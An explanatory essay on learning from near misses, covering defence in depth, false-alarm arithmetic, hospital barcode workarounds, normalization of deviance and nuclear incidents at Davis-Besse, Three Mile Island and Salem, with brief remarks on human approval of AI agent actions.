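# Learning from near misses: designed safeguards, operator practice and AI incident records

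## Near misses, safeguards and the work operators actually do

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it. Airlines, nuclear plants, railways, chemical works and hospitals record such events to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Their records also show how people use safety equipment and rules from day to day, which often differs from what the designers intended. AI developers face the same problem, since some of their safeguards depend on a person reading a warning or approving an action.

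In an invented example, a robot arm stacks boxes inside a fenced cell at a packing plant. A light beam crosses the entrance, and anything that breaks the beam cuts the arm's power. Engineers call such a device an interlock. The arm stays off until someone presses a reset button on a panel around the corner. The crew is supposed to walk to the entrance and check that the cell is empty before pressing it. But cardboard dust breaks the beam a dozen times a shift, and because the cell is always empty, the crew has learned to press the button without looking. One afternoon a mechanic steps through the beam to free a jammed box, and the arm stops. A crew member at the panel reaches for the button as usual. A colleague who happens to be walking past the entrance sees the mechanic and shouts in time to stop the reset.

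The *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, was an arm that could restart with a person in its reach, and it had existed for months before anything happened. An *incident* is any reportable unwanted event, harmful or not. The plant had one when the crew member went to restart the arm with the mechanic inside. Because nobody was hurt, it was a near miss. Two seconds later, it might have been an *accident*, an incident that causes harm.

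The beam, the power cut and the rule about looking are *designed safeguards*, meaning equipment, software or rules that somebody put in place to prevent or limit harm. The shout was not a designed safeguard, because nobody had planned it. The *operator* is the people or organisation running a system, here the crew and the company that employs it. *Operator practice* is what they do in daily work, as opposed to what manuals and design documents assume. To *bypass* a safeguard is to disable, override or ignore it, for good reasons or bad. The crew bypassed the rule about looking every time dust stopped the arm. A *workaround* is an unofficial way of getting work done when equipment or rules do not fit the task. The quick reset was both a bypass and a workaround. If the crew had taped a cardboard hood over the sensor to keep the dust off, that would have been only a workaround, because the beam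 would still have worked.

### Defence in depth

Designers of hazardous plants rarely rely on a single safeguard. They put several in a row, so that when one fails the next can still prevent harm. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a standard account from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels. The first is cautious design and good construction, which should keep the plant from behaving abnormally. The second is control and monitoring systems, which detect and correct faults when they occur. The third is safety systems for the accidents that the designers planned for. The fourth limits the damage in worse accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response off site.

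The strength of the arrangement depends on the levels being independent. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). If a single cause can disable all three, the chance of them failing together may be at least as high as the chance of that cause occurring. The IAEA group gives fire, flooding and earthquakes as examples, since each can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. In the packing plant, dust weakened both the beam and the checking rule. It made the beam stop the arm repeatedly for no good reason, and because of these false stops the crew gradually used the checking rule less.

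The same guidance rules out a tempting inference: the existence of several layers does not justify running the plant without one of them.

A near miss shows which layers failed and which one held. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a US report on data standards for healthcare, describes the sequence with a model from the safety researcher van der Schaaf. An initial failure creates a dangerous situation, the official defences prove inadequate, and then there is an informal recovery, usually by a person who detects the problem, understands it and corrects it in time. A good record of a near miss therefore covers both the weaknesses of a system and the unplanned recoveries that make up for them. The Institute of Medicine thought that people often failed to see the value of the recoveries. The packing plant would learn from its own near miss about the reset habit, and also that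 the mechanic's safety had depended on who happened to be walking past.

When a safeguard holds once, that is weak evidence that it will hold again. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two seals. *Reporting and Investigating Near Misses* (2018), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes how the first seal had failed on several launches and the second had held every time. On 28 January 1986, low temperatures caused both seals to fail, and all seven people aboard Challenger died. No earlier flight had tested the second seal in such cold.

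### What safeguards assume about people

Almost every safeguard relies on people at some point. A warning works only if someone notices it, believes it, understands what it calls for and acts in time. The light beam cuts the power automatically, but its designers still assumed that the person at the panel would treat each stop as a possible intrusion, would know that a clear beam does not prove the cell is empty (the mechanic had already stepped past it), and would walk over to check. In the example, the crew did not believe the warning because, after several hundred false stops, a person in the cell was not the most likely explanation, and crew members who thought so were right nearly every time.

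Some safety specialists use terms that reflect this unreliability. *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (Woodier, 2023), a doctoral thesis that compares healthcare with aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power, follows a convention from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics & Human Factors. Under this convention, a measure that needs a human to act is a "control" and never a "barrier", because nobody can count on it to succeed every time.

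### Work as imagined and work as done

Ergonomists distinguish *work as imagined* from *work as done*. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work as imagined as the assumptions, explicit or not, that people hold about how work should be done. Work as done is how people actually do it, in one case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the distinction to *L'analyse du travail* ("The analysis of work") by Ombredane and Faverge (1955). Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, came to the subject through personnel selection. At a French research centre whose psychologists chose adults for training courses, they found that the selection tests did not correspond to the real tasks. Their book became a foundation of ergonomics in the French-speaking world, according to a history on the website For Work / Against Work.

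Hollnagel argues that the gap between work as imagined and work as done cannot close. He starts from the need to imagine work in advance. A designer has to picture how people will use a machine that does not exist yet, and a manager has to plan next week's shifts. Such plans assume known, controllable conditions, but real conditions, demands and resources keep shifting. People can correct plans for their own work fairly easily because they are present when the plan goes wrong. Those who write procedures for others work in a different place and at another time, with information that is incomplete or partly out of date, and have few chances to learn how the procedures turned out.

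How to respond to the gap is more contentious. Hollnagel argues that managers should find out what shapes the work and keep its variability within acceptable limits. He rejects the older view, which he finds in scientific management and modern "zero accident" programmes, that the procedure is correct and departures from it are faults to remove. He also rejects rewriting procedures to match whatever people happen to do, since practice keeps changing. His approach is sensible, but it depends on somebody knowing how the work is varying, which is hard. The quick reset had gone well outside any acceptable limit, but a manager could have seen only a crew that kept the boxes moving.

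In the talk *Mind the Gap*, human factors specialist Shorrock (2021) distinguishes further versions of work. Of these, work as prescribed (what the rules require) and work as disclosed (what people tell others they do) matter for incident records. Shorrock labels undisclosed practice that departs from the rules "taboo" and gives the preparation of intravenous injections as an example. Near-miss reports are among the few ways designers can hear of such practice, and they depend on somebody being willing to describe it.

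### What counts as a near miss

Whether people report an event depends partly on what they consider a near miss, and definitions differ between industries. The International Maritime Organization's definition, which IALA's *Near Miss* reproduces in a dictionary of navigation terms, requires that only a "fortuitous break" in the chain of events prevented a loss. Read strictly, this excludes the packing plant case, because the colleague was there by chance but shouted on purpose. A guide from the standards body ASTM uses the phrase "fortuitous or intentional break", which would include it.

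Woodier put four versions of a medication error to 14 people working in English healthcare and 22 in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power, and asked what they would call each. These were the commonest answers:

| What stopped the harm | Healthcare (14 people) | Other industries (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Incident (14) | Incident (22) |
| Luck: the patient did not react to the medicine | Incident (9) | Incident (14) |
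| A nurse, before giving the medicine | Near miss (10) | Near miss (14) |
| The system, which prevented the prescription | Near miss (7) | Non-event (21) |

The samples are small, but 21 out of 22 is hard to attribute to chance. People from the other industries explained that in the last case the system had worked as designed, since its designers expected humans to miss some errors. For chemical plants, the AIChE bulletin instead recommends counting any successful activation of a safety device as a near miss, because the device might have failed. Counting every activation shows how often a plant relies on its last defences, but it produces a great many reports. Nuclear staff in Woodier's study suggested a definition between these two, in which a near miss has occurred when several layers of protection have failed and few remain, or when those that remain depend on people. That seems the better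 test, since it is based on how much protection was left.

False alarms fit none of these definitions well. When dust broke the beam, nobody was in danger, so there was no near miss to report. A record limited to near misses would therefore have left out the dust stops, even though a simple count of them would have revealed the hazard that led to a near miss, months before the mechanic stepped in.

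Near-miss counts are also comparable only if organisations define near misses the same way. One English hospital organisation told Woodier of 200 near misses among 24,000 incidents in a year (0.8%), and a mental health organisation of 3,840 among 46,000 (8%). The tenfold difference may reflect different work or reporting habits, but it may equally reflect different definitions, since Woodier found no consistent one across the health service.

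Regulators have not always clarified what counts as a near miss. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote "near misses" into its rule on investigating chemical incidents but declined to define them because it considered the range of such events too broad. It withdrew the change two years later. The related term *precursor* is equally vague. Participants in a National Academies project on the subject used it for anything from the events immediately before an accident to shifts in an organisation's culture. In its narrower and more useful sense, a precursor is an event that completed part of a known path to an accident.

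### From near miss to safety improvement

A near miss makes things safer only if someone notices it, records it, analyses it, acts on the findings and checks that the action worked. Published schemes divide the process into more steps, but these five are enough to see where things go wrong. The Institute of Medicine's scheme has seven modules, and *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (Phimister, Oktem, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2003) sets out seven stages, developed after more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites.

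Near misses are hard to notice because they look like successes. According to the AIChE bulletin, workers at a New Jersey chemical plant had been unable to keep six batches below the maximum temperature. None of those reactions ran away, and nobody investigated. On 8 April 1998 another batch did run away, and the explosion and fire injured nine people.

A near-miss record has to include the details its author may be reluctant to admit. "Mechanic nearly struck by arm" would be true but almost useless to the packing plant unless the author also admitted that nobody checks the robot cell. Some industries therefore take *confidential reports*, where the collecting body knows who the author is but withholds the name from employers, regulators and readers.

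The Institute of Medicine holds that analysts learn more from patterns than from single cases, so they need a common scheme for classifying causes. They also need a way to choose which reports to study in full, because near misses may be 7 to 100 times as frequent as harmful events. To turn counts into rates, they need the *exposure*, which is the number of flights, operating hours or other occasions on which the event could have happened. For example, twelve false stops in a shift is a rate of 1.5 per hour if the arm ran for eight hours, but 12 per hour if it ran for one.

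The packing plant could respond weakly, by reminding the crew of the rule, or strongly, by dealing with the dust and moving the reset button to where the whole cell is visible. Woodier found that healthcare organisations mostly chose weak remedies, such as a revised policy or an extra check, and that few changed the equipment or the workplace.

Checking whether an action worked is the step in learning from near misses that has produced the least evidence. The Institute of Medicine recommends looking in later reports for a fall in the cause that the action addressed, though a fall can also mean that people have stopped reporting. Woodier began by assuming that the transport and nuclear industries had benefited from learning from near misses, but found little evidence there or in healthcare that it had reduced harm. Much of the published argument for learning from near misses relies on the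 disputed assumption that they share causes with accidents. Part of the difficulty is that prevented accidents are hard to count. Some near-miss programmes have lost their funding because their effect could not be proved.

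## Why operators bypass or work around safeguards

The packing plant crew stopped checking the robot cell because dust kept setting off the beam. False alarms lead people in many industries to bypass safeguards, and this can happen even when the warning system is very accurate.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that a warning system catches 99% of real hazards and sounds falsely on 1% of the checks in which nothing is wrong. The hazard is present in 1 check in 10,000. A million checks will then include 100 real hazards, of which the system catches 99. The other 999,900 checks are harmless, but the system sounds on 1% of them, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

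99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 in 100.

Better detection would hardly help, since catching every hazard would add only one real alarm per million checks. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% of harmless checks would make about 1 alarm in 11 real, and cutting it to about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, would make half of them real.

An operator who makes 100 checks a shift would hear roughly one alarm a shift. The chance that the first 100 alarms are all false is 37%, so more than a third of these operators would work for months without hearing a real one. They would correctly conclude that any given alarm is probably false.

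Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake. When it sounds, the probability of a hazard rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, so someone who ignores 100 alarms will on average ignore one real hazard. If checking takes a minute and the hazard can kill, every alarm is worth checking. But the operator loses that minute each time and almost never sees any benefit, so the checks may get shorter and then stop.

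*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that engineers had built sensitive warning systems for cars with low false alarm rates, but most warnings would still be false because collisions are so rare. Drivers dislike false warnings. Pilots who receive collision warnings, and people who approve an AI agent's actions one by one, can face a similar problem.

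### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines *disuse* as the neglect or underuse of automation. It lists false alarms as a common cause, and these often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes one case of operators relying too little on automation and one of relying too much. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

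A remedy for disuse can encourage misuse. If the packing plant's managers persuaded the crew that the beam was reliable, some might treat a clear beam as proof of an empty cell. Parasuraman and Riley also hold designers and managers responsible when they automate a task without considering how people will perform the work left to them. They call this *abuse* and argue that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

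### Equipment that does not fit the task

Hospitals use barcode systems to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer gives an alert if either does not match the prescription. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how staff at five US hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at all five, attended meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures, and examined a month of computer logs from four.

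They found 15 kinds of workaround. In some, nurses left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. Others added steps that the hospital had not authorised. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards and supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands.

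The researchers also identified 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses scanned medicines in the corridor and could not see the cart's warnings from the bedside. Some patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. The system could also reject a correct dose, for example when the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets and the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet. Scanners beeped for most functions, so nurses could easily confuse a warning with a confirmation, and some nurses muted the scanners to avoid disturbing patients.

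The logs recorded an override whenever a nurse documented a medicine as given without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the medicine check in 10.3% of 307,698 administrations and the patient check in 4.2% of 142,203. Their stated reasons point mainly to equipment:

| Check | Overrides with a usable reason | Commonest reason | Second commonest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31,772 | Scan failed, cause unspecified (77%) | Barcode missing or unreadable (16%) |
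| Patient | 6,035 | Wristband missing or unreadable (60%) | Flat battery or other equipment failure (22%) |

These are the nurses' own explanations, and a nurse who skipped a scan to save time could have reported that the barcode would not scan. The logs miss other workarounds because scanning a copied wristband produces the same record as scanning the real one. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) had observers accompany nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 administrations. The hospitals and definitions differed from those in the American study, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, override logs alone are clearly a poor measure of how people use a safeguard.

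Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm, and they thought workarounds could be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, but an earlier analysis of the Dutch data found an association between workarounds and medication errors. The barcode systems were also useful. Over one year at four of the American hospitals, 23,828 mismatch alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do. But there was misuse of the equipment as well as disuse, because some nurses had come to rely on the scanner so much that they no longer read the wristband or the label themselves.

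Some of these problems persist. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, lists missing barcodes, unreliable connections and a poor fit with clinical work among the obstacles to their use.

### Time and production pressure

Even a safeguard that works well takes time. In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. If nurses used a workaround in half of administrations on the quieter shifts, for example, that would mean 85% on the busier ones. Staffing and software both varied between the hospitals, so workload may not explain the whole difference. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, which is evidence against workarounds being mainly a beginner's fault.

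*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes similar pressure in aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight, and the right tools or parts may not be at hand. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, while mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages. Managers value the mechanics who are best at this, and mechanics pass on their methods in unofficial notes. As long as the aircraft keep flying safely, supervisors have little reason to suspect that anyone is departing from the rules.

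### Outdated and unfamiliar procedures

Managers at chemical plants may also know little about how people use procedures. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, interviewed 26 people who used written procedures for tasks such as starting machinery and transferring chemicals at a chemical plant in the southern United States. They also interviewed 13 administrators from several sites of the same company. Asked how often users departed from the procedures, the users gave an average estimate of 30.8% and the administrators 19.8%.

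The gap of 11 percentage points is weak evidence by itself, because the samples were small, answers in both groups ranged from 0 to 90%, and the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of roughly 9 points. The sources of the estimates are more informative. Three administrators relied on internal error reports, and their estimates averaged 5%. Error reports would miss most departures from the rules that end well, so managers who rely on them will tend to think that people follow the rules.

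The two groups also gave different reasons for departures. Five administrators thought some were unintentional, but no user did. Seven users mentioned the habits of their work group, which no administrator did. Some users said they had to depart from procedures that contained errors, and blamed the distance between the people who write procedures and those who do the work. Earlier interviews in the industry, which Mendoza and colleagues review, had found that procedures were often inaccurate or out of date, and that the cost and time needed to maintain them hindered corrections. This made users distrust the procedures. Once people have found several wrong steps, they have less reason to believe that the next odd-looking one is there to protect them.

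Unfamiliarity with a task can make people follow procedures more closely when they have time to read them and the instructions fit. Fourteen of the 26 users said they departed less from procedures on infrequent tasks, because they were unsure of the work and wanted to get it right. But unfamiliarity causes trouble when people do not know what the safeguard requires. In the American hospital logs, 1,385 medicine overrides involved unfamiliar variations on the usual scan, such as medicines patients had brought from home. Some nurses did not know which of several barcodes on a package to scan. In an emergency there may be no time to find out, and reactor crews have sometimes hesitated to use a safeguard partly for that reason.

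### Gradual drift

A large departure from a rule can grow out of many small ones, none of which felt like an important decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in a 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. People depart slightly from a rule and nothing goes wrong, so the new practice becomes normal. They then judge the next departure against the new practice instead of the rule. If a crew shortens a ten-minute test seven times, each time by a tenth of its current length, the test will end up under five minutes. At NASA, each shuttle that returned safely with damaged booster seals made the damage seem more acceptable at the next launch.

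Dekker adds that operators are more likely to bypass some rules because they were written for the worst case. On most days there is time to recover from a mistake, so such a rule looks excessive. The time saved by ignoring it is also much easier to measure than the loss of safety.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, modelled the forces behind the drift. The model treats work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance, which can cause an accident if crossed. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move it towards the safety boundary.

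Defence in depth makes that boundary hard to see. When there are several safeguards, bypassing one usually has no visible effect. Whether that is safe depends on what other people, perhaps in another department, have done to the rest. Rasmussen's example is the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate decisions about the ship's equipment, its cargo, passenger numbers, the schedule and the crew's working patterns had all contributed to the accident. The people who made them were trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and very likely none of them could see how the decisions combined.

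Rasmussen concluded that if a safety measure had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. This claim is hard to test. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced the drift that Rasmussen described, so the model is at least coherent. But the best-known cases come from accident investigations, so we can't tell from them how many organisations drifted just as far without an accident, or noticed the drift and turned back.

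Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, since people tend to use them up. He thought safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He considered the most promising remedy to be making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting people learn to work near it.

### Following rules and adapting them

Dekker contrasts two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job. Following it mostly means matching the situation to the instruction, safety comes from compliance, and organisations should teach and enforce the rules. In the second, a procedure is a resource that cannot specify every circumstance. Applying it takes skill, and safety comes from judging when and how to adapt it. Organisations should therefore find out why practice differs from the procedures and help people develop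 that judgement.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) sets out a serious case for strict compliance: workers cannot foresee every consequence of what they do, and rules protect them against pressure to take on more and riskier work. For example, a mechanic can cite a rule to resist a manager who wants the aircraft back. Rasmussen did not favour policing every deviation, but his account of drift strengthens the case. If the safety of one person's departure from a rule depends on what everyone else has bypassed, that person may be badly placed to judge it.

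The accident statistics are less persuasive. Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He points out that this count means little unless we also know how often pilots depart from procedure on flights that end safely. An international survey cited by Mendoza and colleagues found a correlation between departures from procedure and incidents or near misses, but poor procedures or difficult jobs could cause both.

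Rules also protect people only when people can follow them. Havinga and colleagues followed repair crews at a water company and found that they often stopped a job, usually to hand it to another crew, but seldom because of a procedure. If one crew could not comply at a site, the next would probably face the same conditions, so stopping did not seem to make anyone safer. Workers in labour disputes exploit a similar problem when they "work to rule", nearly halting an operation by following every instruction.

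In an emergency, operators can fail by sticking to a procedure or by departing from it, which Dekker calls a double bind. In 1998 the pilots of a Swissair airliner noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, and the aircraft crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Dekker does not establish that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them, and neither pilot could know how bad the fire was or how long they had. When the outcome is bad, others blame operators for being inflexible if they followed a procedure that no longer fit, or for breaking the rules if they adapted it.

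Stricter enforcement makes people less likely to depart from a procedure wrongly, but more likely to follow it when they should adapt. People who fear punishment will want more evidence before they deviate, and they may not have time to gather it. Giving people freedom without preparing them has the opposite effect. Dekker therefore recommends training people to adapt, but concedes that nobody knows quite how to do it. One researcher made the promising suggestion that airlines decide in advance which tasks overloaded pilots should drop first, and train them to do so.

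Some departures from procedure make a system safer, most clearly when a rule has stopped serving its purpose. In the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were those who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required, when they needed to run. Other departures add protection. *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) analyses helmet-camera footage of workers at a petrochemical company loading chemicals into rail cars and trucks. The workers departed from the written procedure in 32.9% of 1,422 steps, and some of these departures were extra checks. One worker in a follow-up study inspected the bottom of each rail car before loading it from the top, because a broken hatch below could let dirt or water contaminate the product.

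The researchers emphasise that the workers completed every task, but the film covered only 40 procedures, which is too few to be strong evidence of safety. Even if 1 in 50 such procedures ended in an accident, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing none in 40.

A better test of a departure from procedure is whether it still achieves the purpose of the step. In *Performance Analysis Technique*, Ashraf, Jei and colleagues applied this test to a worker draining a column in a simulator of an offshore oil platform. The worker closed two valves in the wrong order, which did not matter because both had to be shut before the next step. The worker also opened a vent quickly instead of slowly, as the procedure required, and on a real platform the pressurised gas could have injured someone or damaged the relief valve. The first departure could justify changing the procedure, while the second called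 for clearer instructions, training or a valve that cannot open fast. An ordinary incident record would have included neither departure, because the task ended without an incident.

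## Nuclear cases: safeguards that crews stopped, replaced or hesitated to use

Nuclear plants automatically log when pumps start and valves close, so investigators can often reconstruct to the second what a crew did with a safeguard, and then ask the crew why. The events below took place between 1977 and 1986. The events at two American plants, Davis-Besse and Salem, did no harm, but Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were accidents. In both accidents, engineers had found an important weakness more than a year earlier.

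### Shutting down and cooling a reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators or an automatic system can stop this chain reaction by inserting neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. Engineers call a rapid shutdown a trip or a scram. The fuel keeps producing heat afterwards because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat is at first only a few per cent of full power, but it can melt the fuel if nothing removes it. In the American plants described here, water at high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry and the water around the core gets hotter, which raises its pressure. A relief valve then opens to limit the pressure, but it also lets water escape. Unless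 emergency pumps replace this water, the core is eventually uncovered and the fuel overheats.

### Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie in Ohio lost feedwater while running at 9% of full power. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. Water escaped and the pressure fell. The plant's emergency pumps inject water when the pressure drops, since a drop usually means a leak, but the operators cut them back even though the reactor needed the water.

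The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that keeps the system at the right pressure. They had no gauge for the water level in the core, and a full pressuriser normally means a full system. But the relief valve sits on top of the pressuriser, so when it stuck open, steam escaped and water rose to take its place. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed more water into the tank, so its level rose while the system was losing water.

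Operators had also been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. Cutting back the pumps therefore seemed the safe thing to do. After about 20 minutes the crew realised that the valve was open, and they stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the crew at Three Mile Island on similar grounds in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

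The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated the event. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested that the company tell its customers when it was safe to stop the pumps. A colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo. He warned that at full power the same event could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and he proposed specific instructions. Staff who dealt with customers worried that following these instructions could fill the pressuriser, and asked another group to settle the matter. Thirteen months after Dunn's memo, the group had not replied and no warning had reached other plants.

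At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox design, which was running close to full power. The reactor tripped, and the relief valve opened and stuck. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had been signalled to close, and the crew took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the event. The pressuriser level rose, and within a few minutes the crew had stopped one pump and cut back the other. Nobody closed the second valve for more than two hours, and much of the core was destroyed.

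The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the pumps running in its early stages. But it did not attribute the accident to the crew alone. It also found that the plant's procedures for leaks and for the pressuriser were inadequate and could lead operators to do the wrong thing, and that both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

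In both events, a gauge misled the crew in much the same way, and the crews responded similarly. But the reactor at Three Mile Island had been producing more power, so its crew had roughly ten times as much decay heat to remove, and the leak there lasted about seven times as long. Davis-Besse's harmless outcome was therefore poor evidence that cutting back the pumps was safe, as Dunn had recognised. It is less certain that the proposed instructions would have prevented the accident, because crews would have had to trust them over what years of training had taught them about the pressuriser.

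### Salem in 1983

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, electric current held the control rods above the core. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series, and opening either one would let the rods fall, so the reactor could still shut down if one breaker failed. When instruments detected a dangerous condition, an automatic signal went to a relay in each breaker, and the relay was supposed to open the breaker.

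On 25 February 1983, neither breaker at Salem's first reactor opened on the automatic shutdown signal, so the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Their switch also triggered a separate opening device in each breaker, and the control rods dropped.

The automatic signal had also failed three days earlier, on 22 February, and the operators had shut the reactor down by hand. *Fission Stories #106*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, reports that control room instruments and computer data both showed that the breakers had not opened until the operators acted. The staff missed this and restarted the reactor. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report*, the first failure was discovered only because of the second.

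The oversight is understandable because a successful manual shutdown leaves the plant shut down, as intended. To find the failed safeguard, someone had to compare the time of the automatic signal with the time the breakers opened. If the breakers had worked on 25 February, the 22 February event might have stayed on record as an ordinary shutdown, with the automatic system's failure hidden by the operators' skill.

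The two breakers offered less protection than their number implied because they shared a weakness. The NRC attributed both failures to excessive wear in the relays, caused by improper maintenance. The breakers had failed before, most recently on 9 January. Workers had then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made them stick, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* adds that the plant lacked an adequate programme of preventive maintenance and that information from the vendor was poorly controlled. (ATWS, "anticipated transient without scram", is the industry's term for an expected disturbance in which the automatic shutdown fails.)

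On 24 March, 27 days after the second failure, the NRC's *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station* (1983) gave the investigators' findings to every American company with a light-water reactor, the usual type. A separate task force studied what the failures meant for other plants. Problems then emerged with other breaker models at the McGuire and San Onofre plants, so the lesson applied beyond Salem. The NRC advised plants to test and maintain their breakers more thoroughly and to make operators more aware of what to do when an automatic shutdown fails.

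Better-prepared operators make the reactor safer, but they also make it easier to overlook a broken automatic system. The remedy has to include reviewing every shutdown, even those that go well. Before allowing Salem to restart, the NRC took up several management issues, including the plant's handling of such reviews, its slow reporting of events and its testing of equipment after maintenance.

### Davis-Besse in 1985

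On 9 June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater for nearly 12 minutes. A team of four NRC specialists interviewed the crew, had the failed equipment put under quarantine and compared the interviews with the plant's logs. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) gives this sequence:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One of two main feedwater pumps stops; the reactor trips 30 seconds later |
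| 1:40 | The other main pump, cut off from its steam supply, stops delivering water |
| 1:41:08 | An operator presses the wrong buttons and isolates both steam generators |
| 1:41:31 and 1:41:44 | Both auxiliary pumps run too fast and stop |
| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators now count as "dry" under the emergency procedure |
| 1:51:30 | A small electric pump begins to supply water |
| 1:53:22 and 1:54:46 | The auxiliary pumps deliver significant flow |

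The two auxiliary pumps were the designed safeguard against losing the main feedwater. A control system started them if the water in a steam generator fell too low. The same system closed off a steam generator if its steam pressure fell too low, because that could mean a pipe had broken.

Operators at Davis-Besse had learned to start a safety system manually when they expected it to start automatically, so that it would act sooner. One operator therefore got permission to start the auxiliary pumps, but pressed the two buttons for low pressure instead of the two for low water. The system responded as if pipes had broken at both steam generators and cut off the water to both.

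This early action could have gained little. According to the log, the automatic system had detected low water in one steam generator four seconds before the operator pressed the buttons. It detected low water in the other generator five seconds after the operator pressed them, but by then the false low-pressure signal had priority.

The mistake was easy to make. The panel had five similar pairs of buttons with unclear labels, at knee height behind the main console. The operator had never used them before, and the training simulator did not include them. Toledo Edison, the plant's owner, already knew that an error there could cut off the water, and had told the NRC in January that the buttons needed improvement. It planned to finish the change in late 1986.

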